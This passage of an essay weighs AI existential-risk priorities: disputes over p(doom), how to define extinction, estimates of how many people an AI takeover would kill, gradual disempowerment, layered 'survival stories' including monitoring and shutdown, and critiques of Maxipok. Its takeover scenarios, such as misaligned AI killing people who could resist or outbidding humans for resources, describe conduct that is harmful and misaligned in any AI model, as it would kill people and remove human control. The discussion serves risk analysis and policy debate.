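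Forecasters' track records cannot settle whose estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second may overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Reliably detecting this error would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

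They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. They also reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. A reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, governments should also check that their policies would be good if the risk turned out to be high.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for such events are useful and can inform policy. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, in which probabilities express degrees of belief. But they largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. Their main question, which this criticism misses, is whether anyone can defend a particular number to the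 people who would bear the burden of acting on it.

Shapira concedes that p(doom) has faults, but he asks his podcast guests for theirs because it gives him a starting point for working out where they stand. The fuller defence is that the figure captures what people care about, even if it misses nuances, and that their policy views often follow from it. This is plausible when estimates differ widely, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent will rarely support the measures that someone at 50 per cent considers urgent. Smaller differences may matter less. Bates believes that so much cheap and useful work remains undone that it hardly matters for now whether the risk is 1, 10 or 100 per cent. People who expect the same future can also support different policies, as Alice and Bob do.

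### The uses that survive

Asking people for their p(doom) is still a useful way to start a discussion. If one person answers 1 per cent and another answers 60 per cent, they disagree about something, and further questions can reveal whether it is what counts as doom, the deadline or how AI will behave. Matching answers are less informative, because people can reach the same number from incompatible beliefs.

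With a defined event and deadline, a decision-maker can also compare the figure with a threshold. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government would accept its cost only for a cut of at least 0.05 percentage points. The policy is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.5 per cent. The AI experts' median of 3 per cent is above that threshold and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is below it, so the government would have to decide whom to believe. If the policy cost a tenth as much and the threshold fell in proportion to 0.05 per cent, both medians would be above it and the disagreement would no longer affect the decision. Shapira and a guest looked for policies that make sense at every level of p(doom), which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The calculation still needs an estimate of how much the policy cuts the risk, which p(doom) does not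 provide.

A single probability of doom cannot rank interventions that act on different outcomes. Christiano put the chance of a ruined future at 46 per cent, and 15 of those percentage points came from failures that involved neither a takeover nor mass death. A planner who treated his 22 per cent for takeover or his 20 per cent for mass death as the whole problem would have seen no reason to work on those failures.

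## Does it count as survival if AI takes over and humans live on?

A planner who sorts futures into survival and extinction has to decide whether people who live on under AI rule have "survived", and her decision determines what alignment research is for. Christiano did not have to decide this because he listed takeover and mass death separately.

If survival means avoiding human extinction, a takeover that kills all humans is a failure to survive, while one that spares people is survival with a poor future. Alignment research prevents some takeovers of each kind, so it partly improves the chance of survival and partly improves the quality of the future. If survival means avoiding total extinction, even a takeover that kills all humans counts as survival, provided the AI civilisation continues. Almost everything alignment research achieves would then be an improvement in the quality of the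 future.

In the invented example with four interventions, alignment research lowered the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point. If that reduction comes entirely from preventing futures in which AI systems kill all humans and survive, the research does not lower the risk of total extinction. Vaccine stockpiles would still lower that risk by their full 2 points if they guard against pathogens that would leave neither humans nor AI behind.

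### The debate week of March 2025

Users of the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, ran into this problem during Existential Choices Debate Week, from 17 to 23 March 2025. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) asked them how strongly they agreed or disagreed that the next available worker or funder would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Tremlett defined "our" in a footnote as Earth-originating intelligent life, arguing that most of the value at stake probably lies with flourishing digital minds. Another footnote limited the second option to work that improves the future in ways other than preventing extinction.

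Tremlett, who organised the week, clarified before voting began that it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed all humans but went on to live good lives. So anyone who thought this outcome both bad and likely might have a reason to vote "disagree".

The philosopher William MacAskill warned that the word "extinction" would trip people up. Under the footnote, most work on AI safety comes under improving the futures in which "we" survive. Someone whose top priority was to stop a superintelligence from killing every human could therefore end up voting against the priority of extinction. He suggested asking people to compare four activities instead:

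- making sure that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all
- making human-controlled futures better
- making AI-controlled futures better
- making human-controlled futures more likely

Comments in Tremlett (2025), *Discussion Thread*, show that participants read the statement in different ways. Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks AI risk deserves the most attention, but he voted "disagree" because he expects AI to outlast most AI catastrophes. Another user asked whether he had read the scale backwards. William Kiely ignored the footnote because he thought it completely changed the statement's meaning, and he voted "fairly strongly agree".

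During the week, Tremlett considered changing the footnote to count a world where unconscious AI replaces humans as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then need to agree on what has moral value before they could agree on what extinction is. He also asked how to classify a world in which one small part of the AI system has a little value. He preferred to set the first and last of MacAskill's activities against the middle two, which would put preventing takeover on the same side as preventing extinction.

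The definition also affected estimates of the risk. In the written discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, hosted by Tremlett (2025), a user called finm put the chance of total extinction this century far below 1 per cent, finding it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that leaves no AI behind. MacAskill gave 1 to 5 per cent for passing a point of no return after which advanced intelligence never evolves again, such as a disaster that kills humans and most other mammals. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance of extinction at about 90 per cent unless the world enforces one. He thinks AI successors would probably not matter morally, so he counts a takeover that wipes out the biosphere as extinction.

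The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic may be the main route to total extinction. If he is right, a planner who wants to prevent total extinction should favour biosecurity over alignment research, unless she agrees with Colbourn about AI successors.

Some people do not regard survival in this broad sense as an improvement. In a comment on the announcement, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that he would rather see Earth wiped out completely than ruled by misaligned AI. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that aliens could settle most of the space that AI would otherwise take, and he expected them to share more of his values than the AI would. He preferred the takeover only if there were no aliens. On his view, a project that replaced total extinctions with AI takeovers would make the future worse,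 even though it would succeed by the footnote's definition.

Others doubted that the question had much practical use. The forum user jackva argued in *jackva's quick takes* that few interventions differ predictably along this line. Another user compared preventing takeover to preventing serious car crashes, which are bad because they kill people and can ruin survivors' lives. Tremlett told people who saw takeover this way to vote according to where they thought most of the benefit came from, so any average of the votes combined answers to different questions.

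### How many people would a takeover kill?

A planner who wants to prevent human extinction needs to know how likely an AI takeover is to cause it. MacAskill thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the human species survives past 2100 is above 50 per cent and perhaps 80, because sustaining humans would use very little of an AI's resources.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Greenblatt describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, breaks the question down. If misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, with a 25 per cent chance that everyone does. He considers three causes:

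- *Industrial expansion* might make Earth uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. He puts the chance of extinction from this at 15 per cent.
- *The struggle for power* might give AI systems a reason to kill people who could resist. This adds about 5 per cent.
- *A direct wish* to kill people, or to change them so much that they might as well be dead, adds about 4 per cent.

If humans avoid extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of them to die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

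His estimate for industrial expansion is so low because AI systems could spare people by moving everyone into shelters, which would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. An AI might do this if it cared even slightly about people, or if it expected a reward from someone else who did, such as aliens it might meet later.

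Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans might still give them no resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her money on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI might have a better use for it. Greenblatt answered that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, however large that share is in absolute terms. He thought even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

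He later put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself at about 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would provide the motive at 75 per cent, if the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Much of his optimism therefore depends on trade with beings that nobody has observed. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25 to 35 per cent.

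In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects AI to cause either very few deaths or nearly total extinction. People would fight back if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, so an AI that killed billions would have reason to kill the rest. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

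His forecast covers futures with and without a takeover. He gives 29 per cent to extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, 8 per cent to the death of between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to the death of less than 1 per cent. He says this implies 89 per cent expected deaths given a takeover. That figure is right if the first two outcomes happen only through takeovers, the third never does, and the second kills half of all people on average, since (0.29 + 0.04) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89. If takeovers with almost no deaths had a probability of 10 per cent, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to about 70 per cent.

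Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect an AI takeover to kill everyone. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training would give a superintelligence strange goals, and that keeping people alive would not be the best way to achieve them, because the AI would have other uses for the matter and energy that people need. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that the AI would have a reason to kill people early, since those left alive could resist or build a rival AI. Greenblatt finds near-certain extinction implausible. He points out that human coups often kill few people, and that an AI might do better to gain power gradually than to provoke a response by killing many people. His critics reply that coup leaders need subjects to rule, whereas an AI would not.

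The estimates matter if a planner cares specifically about human extinction. Suppose an alignment project lowers the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points, and humans survive whenever it prevents a takeover.

| Estimate | Chance of human extinction given takeover | Fall in the risk of human extinction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 20% to 50%, by 2100 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Greenblatt | 25%, within 300 years of takeover | 0.5 |
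| Levin | 78%, counting a remnant in a "zoo" as extinct | 1.6 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Close to 100% | About 2 |

A biosecurity project that lowered the risk of human extinction by 1 point would look better than the alignment project on Greenblatt's estimate and worse on Levin's. But a planner who thinks takeover ruins the future whether or not humans live would count the full 2 points in every row. Greenblatt and Levin have this sort of planner in mind when they say their disagreement should not change what most people do. Greenblatt also notes that some work could save lives by reducing deaths from failed takeover attempts, even if it doesn't prevent takeover in the long run. Vaccines against a pandemic started by a rogue AI might be an example, though someone who measures only the risk of takeover would give them no value.

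### Losing control without a takeover

Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes cases where AI systems gain power through deals with people and largely honour those deals. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could lose control in a similar way. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP, so companies depend on people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. These needs shrink once AI does the work. States funded by oil instead of taxes already depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

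Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on the state for their income while the state no longer relies on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the milder of the two, people may be richer than they are today, but almost all economic activity serves AI operations and human choices hardly affect it. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. If survival is the only test, relative disempowerment counts as a success, although Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential. It could also lead to extinction. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity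 gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends with everyone dead.

Research on aligning individual AI systems looks less worthwhile under this framing, because society can drift away from human interests even if every system does what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since companies and countries that evade them gain an advantage. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the drift.

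A slow decline could also end in a crash. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt event ends or ruins humanity's future, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and surveillance and disinformation have eroded trust. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into wars that divided governments cannot contain.

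Before the blackout, everyone in this scenario would count as a survivor and no single harm would look existential. Work on disinformation, cybersecurity or job losses would therefore seem irrelevant to a planner who checks separately whether each problem could end humanity. Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different sectors to share data and watch for harms that compound, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. She thinks governments need both approaches.

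One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors can never rebuild, and the reply doesn't explain why they couldn't.

Backup power supplies and sturdier banks would help against the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but would do little about gradual disempowerment, in which the economy may run well without people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques both scenarios and identifies uninterrupted AI progress as a shared assumption. If progress stalled while companies and states still needed human workers, the case for expecting gradual disempowerment would be much weaker.

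### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies the futures in which humanity survives by their route to survival, one of which is a halt in AI progress. The paper starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each "survival story", one of the premises is false.

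| Why humanity survives | Work that gains standing |
|---|---|
| Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Research on the limits of AI, and work on problems other than extremely powerful AI |
| Humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful | Treaties, enforcement and campaigns for a ban |
| Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | Alignment research |
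| People can detect and disable AI systems that want to destroy humanity | Monitoring, tests for hidden goals and reliable shutdown |

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier layers have failed. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the result is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent.

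A funder can use the same product to compare projects. Lowering one layer's chance of failure from 20 to 10 per cent halves the risk, while lowering another's from 90 to 80 per cent cuts it by only a ninth. The funder should look for the largest proportional reduction in risk per dollar, which may not be in the layer most likely to fail.

The layers also have to last. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues consider possible failures of alignment over thousands of years, so a system's good behaviour in its first decade is not enough for the third story. This favours work that keeps AI systems safe as they change or build successors over work that only makes the first powerful system safe.

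If "destroy" means "kill everyone", a takeover by AI systems that keep humans alive belongs to the third story, alongside futures in which AI serves people faithfully. Research that gave AI just enough concern for humans to spare them would then count as a full success. A planner who also wants humans to stay in charge would need more from the third layer, so she would estimate a higher chance that it fails. Monitors looking for AI systems whose goal is to destroy humanity would find none in a gradual disempowerment, so the fourth layer would not protect her from it.

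## Should reducing existential risk come before everything else?

A funder who compares layers of protection against AI has already chosen preventing humanity's destruction as her goal, rather than another such as curing diseases or making governments fairer. The best-known argument for putting existential risk first is in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four".

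### Bostrom's argument

The argument has four premises.

1. *The future could be vast.* The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Minds that run on computers would raise the total much further, to about 10³⁸ lives per century.
2. *Those lives would be worth living.* A civilisation that can settle other stars can probably also give its members decent conditions.
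3. *Well-being adds up.* A happy life counts as much in a million years as it does now, and no less because many other people are happy too.
4. *Failure costs far more than delay.* On the lower estimate, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives, which sounds like a reason to hurry. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today can change the date of settlement by decades at most. If the resources last a billion years, one percentage point of risk is worth as much as 1 per cent of that time, or ten million years of delay.

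Utilitarians should therefore care about safety much more than speed. The third premise can be somewhat weaker, since the numbers are large enough that the conclusion holds even if the future is discounted a little. Someone who counts only people alive now would have to weigh safety against speed differently, because those people may die while they wait.

Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority makes a similar case without assuming space travel or digital minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any given time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. The paper recommends Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, though Bostrom called it at best a rule of thumb.

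A planner who follows Maxipok would give high priority to alignment research, defences against engineered pandemics and preventing nuclear war. She would fund work on poverty or political reform only if it also made catastrophe less likely.

*Astronomical Waste* makes a strong case for putting safety ahead of speed, but it does not compare safety with improving the futures in which humanity survives. Those improvements would benefit the same 10¹⁶ or 10²³ people, so the number of people at stake is a reason for both kinds of work.

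### The demand for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest current case for putting survival first in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they expect any superintelligence built with methods or knowledge at all like today's to kill everyone. In their view everyone alive now is at stake, so their argument doesn't depend on how many people might live in other galaxies.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building such a system. Their book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they present as an illustration because they are not policymakers or experts in international law. Another page, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, accepts that some countries might go ahead anyway, so it calls for monitoring and strict enforcement. It cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents.

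Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn as they call for global AI shutdown* interprets this as rejecting everything short of a ban, including safety tests of AI models and research into how they work internally.

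### Safer but worse

The most direct critique of Maxipok is *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill and Assadi (2026) summarised for the EA Forum in *Against Maxipok*. *Beyond Existential Risk* relies on the formula that splits an action's impact into two parts. The existential impact is the change in the probability of survival, *P*, times the baseline value of surviving. The trajectory impact is the new *P* times the change in the value of surviving.

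The essay's counterexample to Maxipok is a world government that prevents bioterrorism. If the baseline value of surviving is 1, the government adds 0.01 by reducing existential risk but subtracts 0.05 through its other effects. Under Maxipok, creating it would still be right, despite the net loss of 0.04.

The answer depends on how large the risk is. If the government eliminated a risk of 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the expected value would rise from 0.90 to 0.95. The two options are equally good when the risk equals the loss of value, which is 5 per cent.

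By the same calculation, someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast should want a halt even if it has serious side effects. Suppose she thinks humanity has a 5 per cent chance of survival without a halt and a 50 per cent chance with one. The halt's existential impact is +0.45. If enforcing it made the surviving future only half as good, the trajectory impact would be 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, for a net gain of 0.20. Without a halt, a reform that made the surviving future 5 per cent better but didn't affect the chance of survival would add only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, because there would probably be nobody left to benefit.

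Someone this pessimistic can put survival first without a particular view of how good the future would be if humanity survived. Someone who thinks the risk is lower needs another reason to do so.

### Are nearly all futures excellent or worthless?

Maxipok could still be a good guide if cases like the world government never came up among the most important decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* states this condition precisely as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at preventing catastrophe. "Near-best" could mean 90 per cent of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88 per cent.

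The main support for this claim is Dichotomy, the view that the value intelligent life from Earth adds to the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high figure, and that no action can move it outside those two clusters. Suppose also that people can make the high cluster more likely, and that differences in value within a cluster are comparatively tiny. Then the only way to do much good is to make catastrophe less likely.

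Dichotomy seems implausible at first, because a dictator with permanent control of the world could apparently make the future anything from wonderful to terrible. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe Dichotomy anyway.

The first is that good civilisations may converge, so that one good enough to reach 1 per cent of the possible value might be drawn towards 90 per cent. One reason to expect this is that people may satisfy their selfish desires sooner than their moral ones. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(*x*) + 0.001*y*, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on moral goals. Once she has spent 1,000 on herself, she gains more satisfaction by spending the rest on her moral goals. With a fortune of a million, she would devote 99.9 per cent to them.

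But some selfish desires have no limit. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to own as many star systems as possible. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their competition can use up any amount of wealth. Others may sincerely pursue mistaken moral goals, such as filling the galaxy with temples. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid any argument that could change his mind.

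A reader on the EA Forum argued that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should converge on similar views as they share evidence. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for people with fixed aims, since someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows could share everything they know and still disagree.

The second reason is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. Imagine a hundred billion happy and free people, in a world with no war and very little suffering. It is hard to believe that any future could be so much better that we should give this one up for a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching it and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. The function tanh, which levels off at 1, is a way to model this intuition. If total well-being in this utopia is 2, its value is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, and a utopia with ten times as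 much well-being is worth only about 0.04 more.

The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, yet high enough that the world isn't close to it already. A limit also makes the value of an action today depend on how many happy beings live elsewhere or lived in the past, which seems irrelevant. If there are many alien civilisations, anything humans do changes the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve is almost straight, so a planner who believes in the limit would choose much as if there were none. If there is no matching limit on how bad a future can be, bad futures could still differ enormously in value.

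The third reason is that the best use of resources may be far better than nearly all the others. More precisely, the claim is that other uses with positive value produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as the near-best ones. If so, a civilisation that didn't make what the essay calls "valorium", whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources, would achieve almost nothing by comparison with one that did. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer designed to generate as much pleasure as possible per joule.

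Even if most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, future people may still create valuable ones, just as General Motors is likely to make a car although most possible arrangements of car parts don't make one. The argument depends on how future people are likely to use resources, and there is little evidence about that. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Few people would exchange ten years as good as their best moments for a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience. They may be unable to imagine how good that experience could be, since humans did not evolve for joy. MacAskill and Assadi wouldn't bet on this third claim, but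 they don't rule it out.

They also have two objections to Dichotomy that apply even if one of these claims is true.

Different groups may divide up the resources of space. Suppose a group that makes valorium controls 30 per cent of them and the others create almost nothing of value. If the best possible future is worth 1, this one is worth 0.3, which is neither excellent nor worthless. If survival is nearly certain, raising that group's share by one percentage point adds about 0.01, while raising the chance of survival by one point adds only 0.003.

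The forum reader who defended limited convergence replied that the division might instead support Dichotomy. With a vast number of groups, good and bad territories would average out and nobody could change the average much, so the best strategy would be to ensure civilisation survives until the division. This argument works if the groups' values vary independently. But a single ideology that spreads widely before space settlement begins could shift the average.

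The second objection is that a planner may be unsure whether the futures fall into two clusters. She should then average over both possibilities, and the average has plenty of probability in the middle. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that Dichotomy holds. Suppose also that the world government would do no lasting harm if Dichotomy holds, and that survival is worth the same whether or not it does. The expected trajectory impact shrinks from −0.05 to −0.01, a loss that exactly cancels the gain in survival. She would have to be more than 80 per cent confident in Dichotomy to choose the world government.

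The average could still favour Dichotomy if the best futures are much better when Dichotomy is true. A planner might give extra weight to the valorium view because much more is at stake if it is right. But then she should also consider views on which valorium is 100,000 or ten billion times better than other uses of resources, rather than 1,000 times. Unless her confidence in these views falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme one she can think of will determine her choice.

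MacAskill and Assadi recommend that planners think about "grand challenges" instead of existential risk alone. These are events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Existential risks would still qualify, as would setting the first rules on who owns resources in space. This wider category is useful only if the effects of such early choices last. If only total extinction had lasting effects, planners should concentrate on preventing it. Most alignment research would then lose its priority, because an AI civilisation could outlive humanity and extinction would not be total.

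### Does a rule of thumb need to be true?

The most forceful reply on the forum was that a rule of thumb cannot be false. One reader argued that Maxipok should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might realistically follow. A counterexample shows only that the rule sometimes fails, which Bostrom had already admitted. To replace it, planners would need practical guidance for finding better options and evidence that people who follow this guidance do better.

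The reply is fair to Bostrom, but it is also a concession that reducing existential risk doesn't always come first. The two-part formula suggests making an exception when an action would greatly change the value of survival but barely affect its probability. Lasting constitutional choices fit this description better than most safety research.

The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most of the things that could become permanent and predictably make the future worse might leave it worth less than 10 per cent of what it would otherwise be. They would then count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. On this view, the rare exceptions include a permanent 5 per cent loss and a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. Nobody has shown how rare such cases are, so the weaker form makes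 Maxipok more plausible but doesn't establish it.

Maxipok also has a political advantage. Another reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values should last forever. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would rely on this kind of common interest. In the formula, common interest lets the same effort achieve a larger change in *P*. It does not help much if the agreement creates an authority that later settles the contested questions of value.

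### Why later risk has to fall

The world-government calculation gives survival a fixed value of 1. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this value depends on how dangerous later centuries are. His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, assumes that each century humanity survives has the same value *v* and that each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

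v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four times as much as a single century if existential risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and does nothing about later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival brings the value of this century, *v*, plus the expected value of all later ones, v(1 − r)/r, and these add up to v/r. The action is therefore worth

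fr × v/r = fv

When *r* is high, the action is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can expect to survive for less time afterwards. These two effects cancel out, so the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on *r*. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth half of *v*, the value of one century, and so is halving a risk of 2 per cent. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only *v*.

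If planners measure cuts in risk in percentage points, a cut of a given size is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, which is 0.05*v* when the risk *r* is 20 per cent and 0.5*v* when it is 2 per cent.

Thorstad (2023) uses similar reasoning in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* against Bostrom's claim about a hundred million lives. Bostrom's tiny cut applies to the total risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in each century, even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, so the tiny cut in total risk would require an enormous cut in the risk per century.

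Reducing one risk is also worth less when other dangers remain. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion cut the risk from biological threats by 1 per cent. Their most favourable figure was about 13 cents. Thorstad calculates that this rises to $50 if humanity faces an overall extinction risk of 20 per cent each century, and to $250 if the spending lowers biological risk only in this century. His benchmark for good global health programmes is about $100.

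He also doubts that the future population will be as large as Bostrom assumed. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, one projection gives only 20 to 30 billion future people. The projection leaves out digital minds, which could matter far more than birth rates if they exist and have interests.

Even under more optimistic assumptions, cutting the risk is worth little if the risk starts high. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the cut is worth *fv*/*r*. Cutting the risk by a tenth is then worth 50*v* at a starting risk of 0.2 per cent, but only 0.5*v* at 20 per cent. In the original model, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth just 0.56*v* if the risk starts at 20 per cent.

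The value can become astronomical if humanity is living through a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by a long safe one. If the danger lasts *N* centuries and the safe future afterwards is worth V_safe, most of the action's value comes from

fr × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe

This is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. The table gives the full value of cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth this century.

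| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if the danger passes quickly and later risk becomes very low. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and finds them weak. People may become wiser, but he sees no mechanism that would make them wise enough. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but the worst risks come from new technology, which keeps advancing. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but a superintelligence that controlled Earth could probably reach Mars too.

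Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, which matters most for AI. Advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by helping a single authority control every other danger. If so, surviving the arrival of AI could secure an extremely long future, and preventing an AI catastrophe could be as valuable as Bostrom thought.

But an authority that could keep risk near zero for thousands of centuries could probably preserve its own values for just as long, so the quality of those values would matter enormously too. In Thorstad's simplest model, a permanent 5 per cent improvement is worth 0.2*v* when the risk is 20 per cent per century and about 50*v* when it is 0.1 per cent. A safer long-term future makes both reducing risk and improving values more worthwhile, so it does not by itself put survival first.

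A halt to AI development would have astronomical value only if it led to lasting safety. If the halt ended after a century and the danger returned unchanged, its value in the simplest model would be at most *v*. For someone who expects AI to kill everyone soon, *v* still includes the rest of everyone's lives, which is reason enough to want a halt.

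## Is it better to improve the futures in which civilisation survives?

If civilisation survives the arrival of AI, its future could still range from very good to barely worth having. Planners can therefore try to improve that future as well as make survival more likely. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Trammell, compares these aims using two numbers. Surviving (*S*) is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and Flourishing (*F*) is the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that raising *F* deserves roughly as much priority as raising *S*.

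### Where the model comes from

The derivation divides the future after 2100 into two cases:

EV = S × (value if civilisation survives this century) + (1 − S) × (value if it does not)

The second term is close to zero, because a catastrophe in this model is whatever leaves the future almost worthless. To have a valuable long-term future, civilisation must also survive later centuries. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can change the chance of that. It then multiplies the value of every option by the same constant, so it can't affect their ranking. Without the constant, the formula becomes

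EV ≈ S × F

The model also assumes that nearly all the value at stake lies after 2100. It counts the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as 100 per cent. It assumes that a catastrophe almost guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero on this scale, and that *F* is positive, since otherwise raising *S* would do harm. A reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* warned that it is dangerous to assume every surviving future is better than none, but the model assumes only that surviving futures are better than none on average.

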